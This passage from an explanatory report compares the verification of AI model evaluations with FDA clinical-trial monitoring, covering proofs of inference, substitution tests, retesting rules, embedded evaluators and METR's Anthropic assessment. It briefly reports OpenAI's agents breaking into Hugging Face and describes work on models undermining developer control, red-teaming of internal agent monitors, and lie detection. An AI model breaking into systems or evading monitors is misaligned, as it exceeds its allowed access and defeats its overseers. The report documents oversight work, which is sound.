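Newer GPUs have their own secure mode, which removes most of the slowdown. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this mode reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's total output by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a model of that size and almost none for one with 70 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), however, reports a delay that users would notice and advises measuring each model separately.

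In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that the secure mode couldn't span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. The newer setup in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also encrypts the connections between GPUs, so hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Developers still have to agree to run their models this way.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

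A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer can use one to prove that a model whose weights have a certain hash produced a certain answer, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a hardware company.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) turned a model into a list of arithmetic constraints. They ran the model on the test questions, then generated a proof that each answer satisfied the constraints. Anyone can use the proofs to confirm the overall score. After release, a customer can challenge the developer to prove that a new answer came from the same weights. Each challenge covers only one answer, but if another model were producing 1% of the answers, 299 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of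 those answers.

Proving one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, and verifying the proof took 2.69 seconds. A language model runs one step for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites a later system that took about as long per token, 2,646 seconds, but for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it can handle Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute, and processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, though, each proof covers only the next token after a 1,024-token passage. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

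Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 per million tokens. That would be affordable for many tests, but the longest text Solberg reports is 16,384 tokens, while an AI agent attacking a network may need millions. Sable also doesn't fully hide the weights, so it suits open models.

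Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, which makes the calculations exactly repeatable. This version differs slightly from the model companies normally serve. For one model in Solberg's tests, the two versions ranked the same next token as most likely only 86.3% of the time. For two other models, the whole-number versions' exam scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals'. Unless the developer serves the whole-number version to customers, the proof would cover a slightly different model from the one they use.

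In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculations that the developer's ordinary system performs. The design also commits the developer to its hidden system prompt and reasoning budget, which a hash of the weights doesn't cover. The tradeoff is that, at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. So far, Song has complete proofs only for small models.

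These proofs cover only the model's calculations, but the score in the intrusion tests also depends on the target computers and the scoring program. South and colleagues ran into the same problem with a programming test, where a private proof of the score would also have to show that the code the model wrote ran correctly.

#### Statistical tests for substitution

Even if the developer won't cooperate, an outsider can compare the released model's answers with those of the model an evaluator tested, which could reveal that the two models differ. The same methods are usually meant to detect whether a provider is secretly serving a cheaper model to save money.

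In model equality testing, the auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the original model and from the service, then measures how much the two sets differ. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the sets, say 1,000 times, and measures the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the two sets probably came from different models. An evaluator could save a few hundred answers during the original test and compare them in this way with answers from the released model.

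Cai and colleagues found that the test often missed subtle changes. For smaller models, it detected a switch to a compressed version less than 20% of the time. When the provider of a larger model used the compressed version for only 20% of requests, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

They also trained programs to recognize a model from its writing. In earlier work, such programs had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but when one model was a compressed copy of the other, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Comparing log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token is, worked better, but many providers don't reveal them, and the auditor needs a copy of the original model.

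Comparing answers can also raise false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness switched off, and the answers never matched exactly. A dishonest provider could evade the comparison by recognizing common test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

Newer tests seem to be better. *AgentProv* (2026) describes one, based on ranking possible answers, that reportedly catches more substitutions than model equality testing. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, costing only cents, and kept false alarms within their limit on all 26 honest services they checked. Their results cover two model families, and part of the method requires running a model locally, which would be difficult for an outsider if the model is closed. These tests are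 cheap enough to run routinely to flag possible substitutions, but a test that flags nothing is weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

### Which updates need a retest?

A developer may update a model every few weeks, and a full evaluation after each change would be impractical. The table gives a rule of thumb for updates to a model that has already had a full evaluation.

| Change | Retest | Evidence to ask for |
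|---|---|---|
| Same weights, prompt, safeguards and settings on new servers | None | Matching hashes, and no clear difference on a saved set of prompts |
| Compressed copy of the same model | Partial | Results for both versions on the same sample of tasks |
| New system prompt or safeguards | Partial | New tests of the safeguards, plus a sample of the ability tasks if the system prompt changed |
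| More reasoning, a larger token budget or new tools, beyond what the evaluator tested | Full test of abilities | Results at the new settings |
| Any further training | Full | Results for the new version |
| A change that the developer can't or won't explain | Full | An explanation first |

The strict rule for further training is based partly on the Llama 4 case, where voters ranked two versions of one model 30 places apart. That ranking didn't measure hacking ability, so the case shows only that tuning can change results a great deal. The rule for larger token budgets has more direct support, because models did much better on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks when they had more tokens.

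Compression lowers some test scores much more than others. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge exam, against 78.2% for the original. But on a mathematics test, compression lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score from 20.4% to 15.2%. A compressed model will usually be no more dangerous than the original, but it might be less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the partial retest should include some.

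A partial retest works only if the original result was far from the threshold. Suppose the evaluator reruns 50 of the 100 intrusion tasks and requires the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval to stay below 20%. To pass, the model can complete at most four tasks. If its true success rate is 3%, it will pass about 98% of the time. If the rate is 12%, it will fail about 73% of the time, even if the update didn't change that rate. The model in the running example therefore needs a full retest after any change that could affect its score.

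Small updates can also add up. If five updates each raise the success rate by two points, a model that started at 12% reaches 22%, though comparing consecutive versions is unlikely to reveal any of the two-point changes. Evaluators should compare each version with the last one that was fully tested, rather than with the previous update, and should set a date for the next full test even if every change looks minor.

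The developer and evaluator should agree on these rules before release, as a device maker does with FDA. They could list the updates they expect, the retest each one needs and the result that would stop it. Any change not on the list would need a full evaluation. If the FRONTIER Act passes and the Commerce Department has to define "substantial modification", it could use a similar list.

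## Monitoring the work and inspecting it afterwards

A retesting plan does little good if the developer skips it and nobody outside the company finds out. In drug trials, the sponsor monitors the work while it is under way so staff can fix mistakes. FDA later inspects some of the places involved.

### How a sponsor monitors a trial

Federal regulations require sponsors to monitor their trials but do not specify how. FDA recommends a risk-based approach, with closer monitoring where an error would do more damage. In the blood pressure trial, monitors might check the records behind every reported stroke but only a sample of participants' weights. The monitoring plan should state how monitors will assess the quality of the data, how often they will review the records, and what is unusual about the remote parts of the trial.

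FDA also recommends central monitoring, in which staff check the combined data from all the sites for missing or inconsistent entries, outliers and possible departures from the protocol. This suits trials with home visits, because the records aren't all in one building.

Suppose individual blood pressure readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and one site has 40 participants. The standard error of that site's average is 15/√40, or about 2.4 points. If the average is 9 points above that of the other sites, the gap is nearly four standard errors, and someone should call the site. The cause could be a faulty cuff or sicker patients. Readings that vary too little are also suspicious. If a site's standard deviation is only 4 points, the staff may be inventing readings close to the number they expect.

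These checks raise many false alarms. If a sponsor runs 20 checks on each of 100 sites, and an honest site would exceed the cutoff on each check 1% of the time, the sponsor should expect about 20 alarms even if nothing is wrong. An outlier is a reason to look at the original records, but most outliers have innocent explanations.

### Do more site visits improve a trial?

German researchers tested this in ADAMON, a study published in 2017. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive monitoring or to risk-adapted monitoring, in which the number of visits depended on the trial's risks. Sites in the extensive group had 2.1 times as many visits, and monitors spent 2.7 times as long there. Independent auditors later visited 156 of the sites and examined the records of 1,618 patients.

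The auditors found at least one major violation of good clinical practice for 996 of the patients, or 62%, and the rate was about the same in both groups. According to the study's confidence interval, extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a major violation by at most about 8 percentage points.

ADAMON is good evidence that sponsors can cut back on monitoring visits. It is less reassuring about monitoring in general, since neither kind prevented most of the violations. But a violation can be serious without changing the trial's result, as when a site loses a signed consent form.

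TEMPER, a British study, tested whether central monitoring picks out the sites with serious problems. In three cancer trials, researchers paired 42 sites that had set off warnings in the central data with 42 similar sites that hadn't, then visited all of them. Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers left out problems with renewing patients' consent, the figures were 86% and 60%. The warnings seem to have some value, but a site with normal-looking data can still have serious problems.

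### What FDA inspectors do

FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring program inspects trial sites, sponsors, contract research organizations, ethics boards and laboratories. Inspectors can't visit every site in a large trial, so FDA picks the ones where a problem would matter most, which tend to be those that enrolled many participants or strongly influenced the result. It may also pick a site because of complaints, an unusual number of adverse events, financial interests or problems found in an earlier inspection.

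Besides comparing the sponsor's data with the source records, the inspectors check whether participants met the entry requirements and gave consent, whether the site reported adverse events, and whether it can account for the drug it received. FDA then assigns the inspection to one of three classes:

- **No action indicated:** the inspectors found nothing that calls for a response from FDA.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** they found problems, but FDA leaves the site to correct them.
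- **Official action indicated:** the problems are serious enough for FDA to consider regulatory action.

An inspection generally requires FDA officers to enter the premises. A trial run largely in people's homes may have no obvious premises, so FDA wants the investigator to name a physical location where a responsible person can give inspectors access to paper or electronic records. That person also helps the inspectors interview trial personnel, in person or remotely. When appropriate, FDA can use a remote regulatory assessment to examine records from a distance.

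For a foreign study run outside FDA's filing procedure, 21 CFR 312.120 requires the sponsor to supply much of the information an inspector would want, including descriptions of the investigators' qualifications, the research facilities, the ethics committee's review and how the sponsor monitored the study. FDA can also ask for the investigator's case records.

FDA inspects few trial sites. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the agency inspected about 1% of them in fiscal years 2000 to 2005. A later study by the same office found that FDA had inspected 1.9% of the American sites and 0.7% of the foreign sites in the applications it approved in fiscal 2008.

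These figures are old, and they make the inspections look weaker than they are. If one of 100 sites invents its data, inspecting three at random has only a 3% chance of finding it. The chance is much higher if FDA chooses that site because the invented data made its results stand out. Staff also don't know in advance whether inspectors will come, so every site has to keep records that could pass an inspection.

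### Monitoring an AI evaluation

Central monitoring takes little effort for an AI evaluator because all the data are already on its computers. Suppose the 100 intrusion tasks ran on five servers, with 20 tasks on each, and the model completed none of the tasks on one server. If every task had a 12% chance of success, a given server would have no successes about 8% of the time, and at least one of the five would have none about a third of the time, so the lack of successes is weak evidence of a fault. But if attempts on that server typically ended after 40,000 tokens and attempts elsewhere used 2 million, something probably broke. An evaluator can often detect a fault from the attempts' lengths, error messages and running times before it is apparent from the scores.

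The evaluator should check these figures during the first few attempts, when a fault is easy to fix. If it repairs the slow server and reruns only the failed tasks, the total can rise but not fall, so it should rerun all 20 tasks.

An evaluator can supervise itself in this way, much as a sponsor does. But few AI tests have an inspector like FDA, which chooses what to examine and which the developer can't refuse. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide one.

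### Levels of assurance and levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their findings are mostly limited to one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organization, including its security and how its managers make decisions. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

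The first level is roughly the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier developers generally. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. Many of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that audit or evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they concede that even the best current audits can't rule out deliberate deception by a company. FDA's inspectors can't fully rule it out either, although they can search the files themselves.

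Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when one of those conditions fails. For example, the findings might lapse if the developer trains the model further.

A separate scale describes what access the evaluator receives. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests three levels of access and matches them to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative processes".

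| Level | Access to the model | Example of the information supplied | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | The system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some internal activity, and train the model further on chosen data | How the developer ran its own tests, with sample sizes | A large jump in ability |
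| AL3, white-box | See and change all the internal activity | Full internal test reports and transcripts | A release decision depends on the result |

The match with the code is the researchers' interpretation, so a developer could argue that the code requires less. The last column is still a useful guide. In the running example, a release decision depends on the 12% result, so evaluators would need AL3 on this scale, but most outside evaluators get something closer to AL1.

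Third-party evaluators also get little time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can run existing tests in a week but will usually have no time to build a better harness or repeat a test that went wrong. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work.

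### How much access does an audit need?

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho used three tasks to measure when an auditor could manage without deep access. For each task, they trained small neural networks to act as the auditor and varied how much of the model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

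| Task | What helped most | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | More queries and a larger auditing network | With a fairly large network, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10; more access cut it by about 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer that secretly substitutes the model's answer to a different input | Access | With the model's final answers alone, the auditor did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.5), however many queries it made |
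| Detect lies by a language model | Access to one internal layer | AUROC was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access |

The first result makes sense because the difference between two groups shows up in the answers, so the auditor mostly needs enough answers. In the second task, the developer picked plausible-looking substitute answers, so the auditor could spot them only by checking whether the internal activity fitted the question.

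For lie detection, almost all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC reached 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer might protect most of its secrets by showing auditors only the layer nearest the output.

The lie detectors were much worse at catching kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often made this worse. An auditor who validates a lie detector on one kind of lie shouldn't assume it will catch another.

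None of the three tasks measures a dangerous ability. The first two used tiny models with five inputs, and the lie detection task used open models that researchers had mostly told to lie. The figures therefore don't show how much access a hacking test needs. They suggest that a regulator should set access requirements separately for each kind of audit, and that Goyal and colleagues are right to treat computing power and data as part of what developers give auditors. A developer that won't open its model could at least pay for a larger token budget, which hacking tests often lack.

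### Evaluators inside the company

Even with perfect access to a model, an outside evaluator can't see how the developer uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do the same job. It notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

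METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They had to answer seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR and Redwood later each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks to test its monitoring, and again found new weaknesses.

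These visits were useful, but the developers agreed to each one and helped set its limits. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a requirement that developers give a reason when they refuse a request for information. They also list unannounced assessments as an option. These would be closer to FDA inspections and would give a company less chance to tidy up beforehand.

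An evaluator who shares an office with the company's staff for months may come to see problems as they do. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems, and developers would worry about evaluators taking secrets to other companies.

#### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behavior,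 and Goodfire is a company that analyzes what happens inside models.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments across the company | A defined subject for each assessor |
| Access | Similar to that of employees | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Duration | Continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
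| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors control their reports, with some restrictions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see the models' raw reasoning, a large number of old transcripts and some of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

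The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Those may be OpenAI's most capable models, and their use inside the company is one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the management will see the results.

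Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An FDA inspector, by contrast, can report a nurse's answers without the hospital's permission.

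OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and security researchers commonly accept this. There is much less reason to delay a finding that a company exaggerated its test results. METR published its main report on Anthropic one week after finishing the work, which shows that a company's review needn't take long.

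OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the new program fell far short of that promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the program as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise. The program could still grow, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

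Anthropic's terms are clearly better on access and scope, but both companies can redact the evidence behind a published conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic has shown how much the ability to redact matters.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for crossing it. The company must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other resources. Cotra works for METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

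In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence on this subject, writing that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it gave METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied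 a factor of 1.97.

"Less than 2" was true of the central estimate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. Outsiders who read only the public version couldn't have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

#### What METR saw and found

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

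METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index combining the models' scores on many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

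METR also estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while stressing that this was a rough judgment. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. This lower figure doesn't put Anthropic below the threshold, because the threshold, as Cotra summarizes it, depends on the total acceleration and not on AI's share. But a small change in the policy's wording could have reversed that result, and an evaluator needs to settle such points before looking at the data.

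#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

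Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed.

An outside reader of the November report can check only part of it.

| Claim | What an outside reader can check |
|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | Repeat part of the calculation with released models, but not with the unreleased ones |
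| Growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration | Follow the argument, without Anthropic's internal records |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Very little, since this is METR's judgment of mostly private evidence |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

The first claim depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one sudden improvement and otherwise no change in pace. That explanation fails once the internal models are included.

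Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If faster AI research is dangerous, a detailed account of how one company achieved it might make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular one served. FDA handles trade secrets by seeing everything itself and withholding some of it from the public. Here, METR saw the evidence but had no power to decide anything, and no regulator received it as part of the process.

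#### How Anthropic used the result

METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from the published material that the company had crossed it.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In the week that METR published its findings, the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it wasn't relying on what it had observed from current ones.

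It's hard to tell how much METR influenced Anthropic's change in public position. Anthropic supplied the data and reviewed the report before publication, so it knew the findings before its investors did. The policy also counts expected acceleration, which let Anthropic declare the threshold met without accepting that its August statement had been wrong. But the change came within days of an outside assessment, and would have been less likely if METR's conclusions had stayed confidential.

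The case also shows the limits of a single threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so its main measurement can't establish whether the company was above or below it. More public evidence would have helped readers judge METR's reasoning, but it wouldn't have removed that uncertainty.

### Who inspects the evaluators?

Readers of the November report have to trust METR, which has taken some steps to earn that trust. In its list of updates, it disclosed two security incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. It also announced raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one company. But METR chose what to disclose in each case, and no inspector checked it.

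Voluntary standards let readers compare one assessment with another. Transluce, for example, will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. But readers still have only the evaluator's description of those conditions.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. This would be a better model than FDA in one respect. Inspectors of AI evaluators have to keep up with a technology that changes every few months, and a nonprofit could probably hire people who can do that more easily than a government agency could.

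The inspectors could work much as FDA's do, choosing a published report without warning, asking for all the transcripts and discarded runs behind it, and rerunning some of the tasks. Suppose an evaluator publishes 20 reports a year and inspectors examine two at random. If one report is bad, they have a 10% chance of picking it. If the evaluator discards inconvenient runs in half its reports, they have a 76% chance of picking at least one of those. A few inspections can therefore catch an evaluator that often discards such runs, but will usually miss a single bad report. The inspectors would do better to start with reports that supported an important release.

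Public bodies have only some of what they would need to check outside evaluators' work. The European Commission could use its powers over developers to check an evaluator's result indirectly, but it would need enough technical staff to repeat difficult tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled staff and access to unreleased models, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is in much the same position, and it was set up to test models, not to supervise other testers.

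In the United States, Illinois's rules on auditors and the FRONTIER Act's licenses for verifiers could give governments some control over who does the work. But a license is a weak check if nobody examines the holder's work afterwards, as FDA's audits of accredited device laboratories showed.

Congress can already subpoena a company's records, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for it to subpoena Anthropic's and obtain the full METR report. A subpoena might settle what Anthropic knew about its own acceleration, but a committee can't issue one for every model. Routine inspection needs the legal right to see transcripts and permanent staff who can read them, and no American public body yet has both for AI evaluations.

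## Dealing with data that fail the checks

When an inspector finds bad data, FDA has to decide how much other evidence to discard. A nurse's typing error affects one blood pressure reading. If she made readings up, everything she recorded is doubtful, and if her employer encouraged this, every study the company has handled is doubtful too.

### What FDA can do

| FDA's response | When it fits | Legal power behind it |
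|---|---|---|
| Ask for a correction or explanation | The error looks honest, and staff can fix it from the source records | FDA can withhold approval until the sponsor answers |
| Exclude a site and repeat the analysis | The problem is confined to known places or people | The drug law requires substantial evidence that a drug works, and FDA judges which data count |
| Require a new study | Too little evidence remains without the bad data | FDA can refuse an application or withdraw an approval |
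| Disqualify an investigator | The investigator broke the rules or submitted false information, repeatedly or deliberately | 21 CFR 312.70, for drug trials |
| Distrust everything from a firm | Fraud or bribery casts doubt on the firm's other applications | The Application Integrity Policy, which relies on the powers to refuse and withdraw approval |

Most of this power comes from the need for approval. The company has to persuade FDA that the drug works, so FDA can reject a doubtful study without proving fraud in court. If FDA isn't satisfied, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems, and the company can't sell the drug until it has resolved them.

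Disqualification can end a person's research career, so FDA must first give the investigator written notice and a chance to explain, then offer a hearing if it rejects the explanation. A disqualified investigator can't receive experimental drugs or run studies that support an application. FDA also reexamines the data the investigator has already supplied.

The Application Integrity Policy dates from a scandal over generic drugs. According to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), investigators found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug companies and that eleven companies had submitted false data. Under the policy, FDA generally stops reviewing the science in a suspect firm's pending applications until it knows whether the data are reliable. If an application contains fraudulent data, the firm normally has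 to file a new application rather than submit better data for the old one. The new application must identify the false parts of the old one, and the firm's most senior responsible official must certify that it is accurate.

To regain FDA's trust, the firm must remove the people involved from any authority over FDA matters and have outside consultants help search for other wrongdoing. The consultants should send their reports to FDA and the firm at the same time, so that the firm can't soften them first. FDA then inspects the firm again.

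FDA seldom uses the policy now. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* has 11 firms, five of them out of business, and FDA last added a firm in 2011. One reason may be that the policy is aimed at companies that file applications, while many recent cases began at contractors.

### ARISTOTLE: excluding the suspect sites

Apixaban, which Pfizer and Bristol-Myers Squibb sell as Eliquis, prevents blood clots. Its main trial, ARISTOTLE, compared it with an older drug, warfarin, in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The trial had 18,201 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

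While reviewing the Eliquis application, FDA learned that a senior site manager and another monitor in China had altered source records to hide violations of good clinical practice. CardioExchange's *Roller Coaster Path to Approval for Eliquis Uncovered by FDA Documents* (2013) reports that FDA investigators questioned the data from 24 of the 36 Chinese sites. Cossins's *Misconduct Delayed Drug Approval* adds that some patients had received the wrong drug and that staff had failed to report serious adverse reactions.

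FDA repeated the main analyses, excluding more sites each time. It first left out site 1200, where the evidence pointed to falsified data, then all 24 sites where a key researcher was involved, and finally every site in China. The results appear in an exchange of letters under The BMJ's *Oral anticoagulants for prevention of stroke in atrial fibrillation*. A hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate with apixaban than with warfarin.

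| Data included | Patients | Hazard ratio for stroke or a clot elsewhere (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 18,201 | 0.79 (0.66 to 0.95) | 0.89 (0.80 to 1.00) |
| Without site 1200 | 18,166 | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) | 0.90 (0.80 to 1.00) |
| Without the 24 sites | 17,567 | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.99) |
| Without any Chinese site | 17,358 | 0.76 (0.63 to 0.92) | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.98) |

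The results hardly changed, and apixaban looked slightly better without the Chinese sites. Those sites had supplied under 5% of the patients, so their data would have had to be extreme to create the benefit. FDA also chose which sites to exclude based on where the suspect staff had worked. A sponsor choosing for itself might drop the sites with unfavorable results.

FDA reported that bleeding results didn't change materially either, but gave no figures. The researchers who had reviewed these drugs for The BMJ made their own estimate by assuming that staff at the suspect sites had hidden every bleed among patients on apixaban, and that these patients had bled as often as apixaban patients elsewhere. The odds ratio for major bleeding rose from 0.69 to 0.72 when they applied this assumption to the 24 sites, and to 0.73 when they applied it to all the Chinese sites. Both results still clearly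 favored apixaban. The true figure could be worse only if patients at those sites bled more than patients elsewhere.

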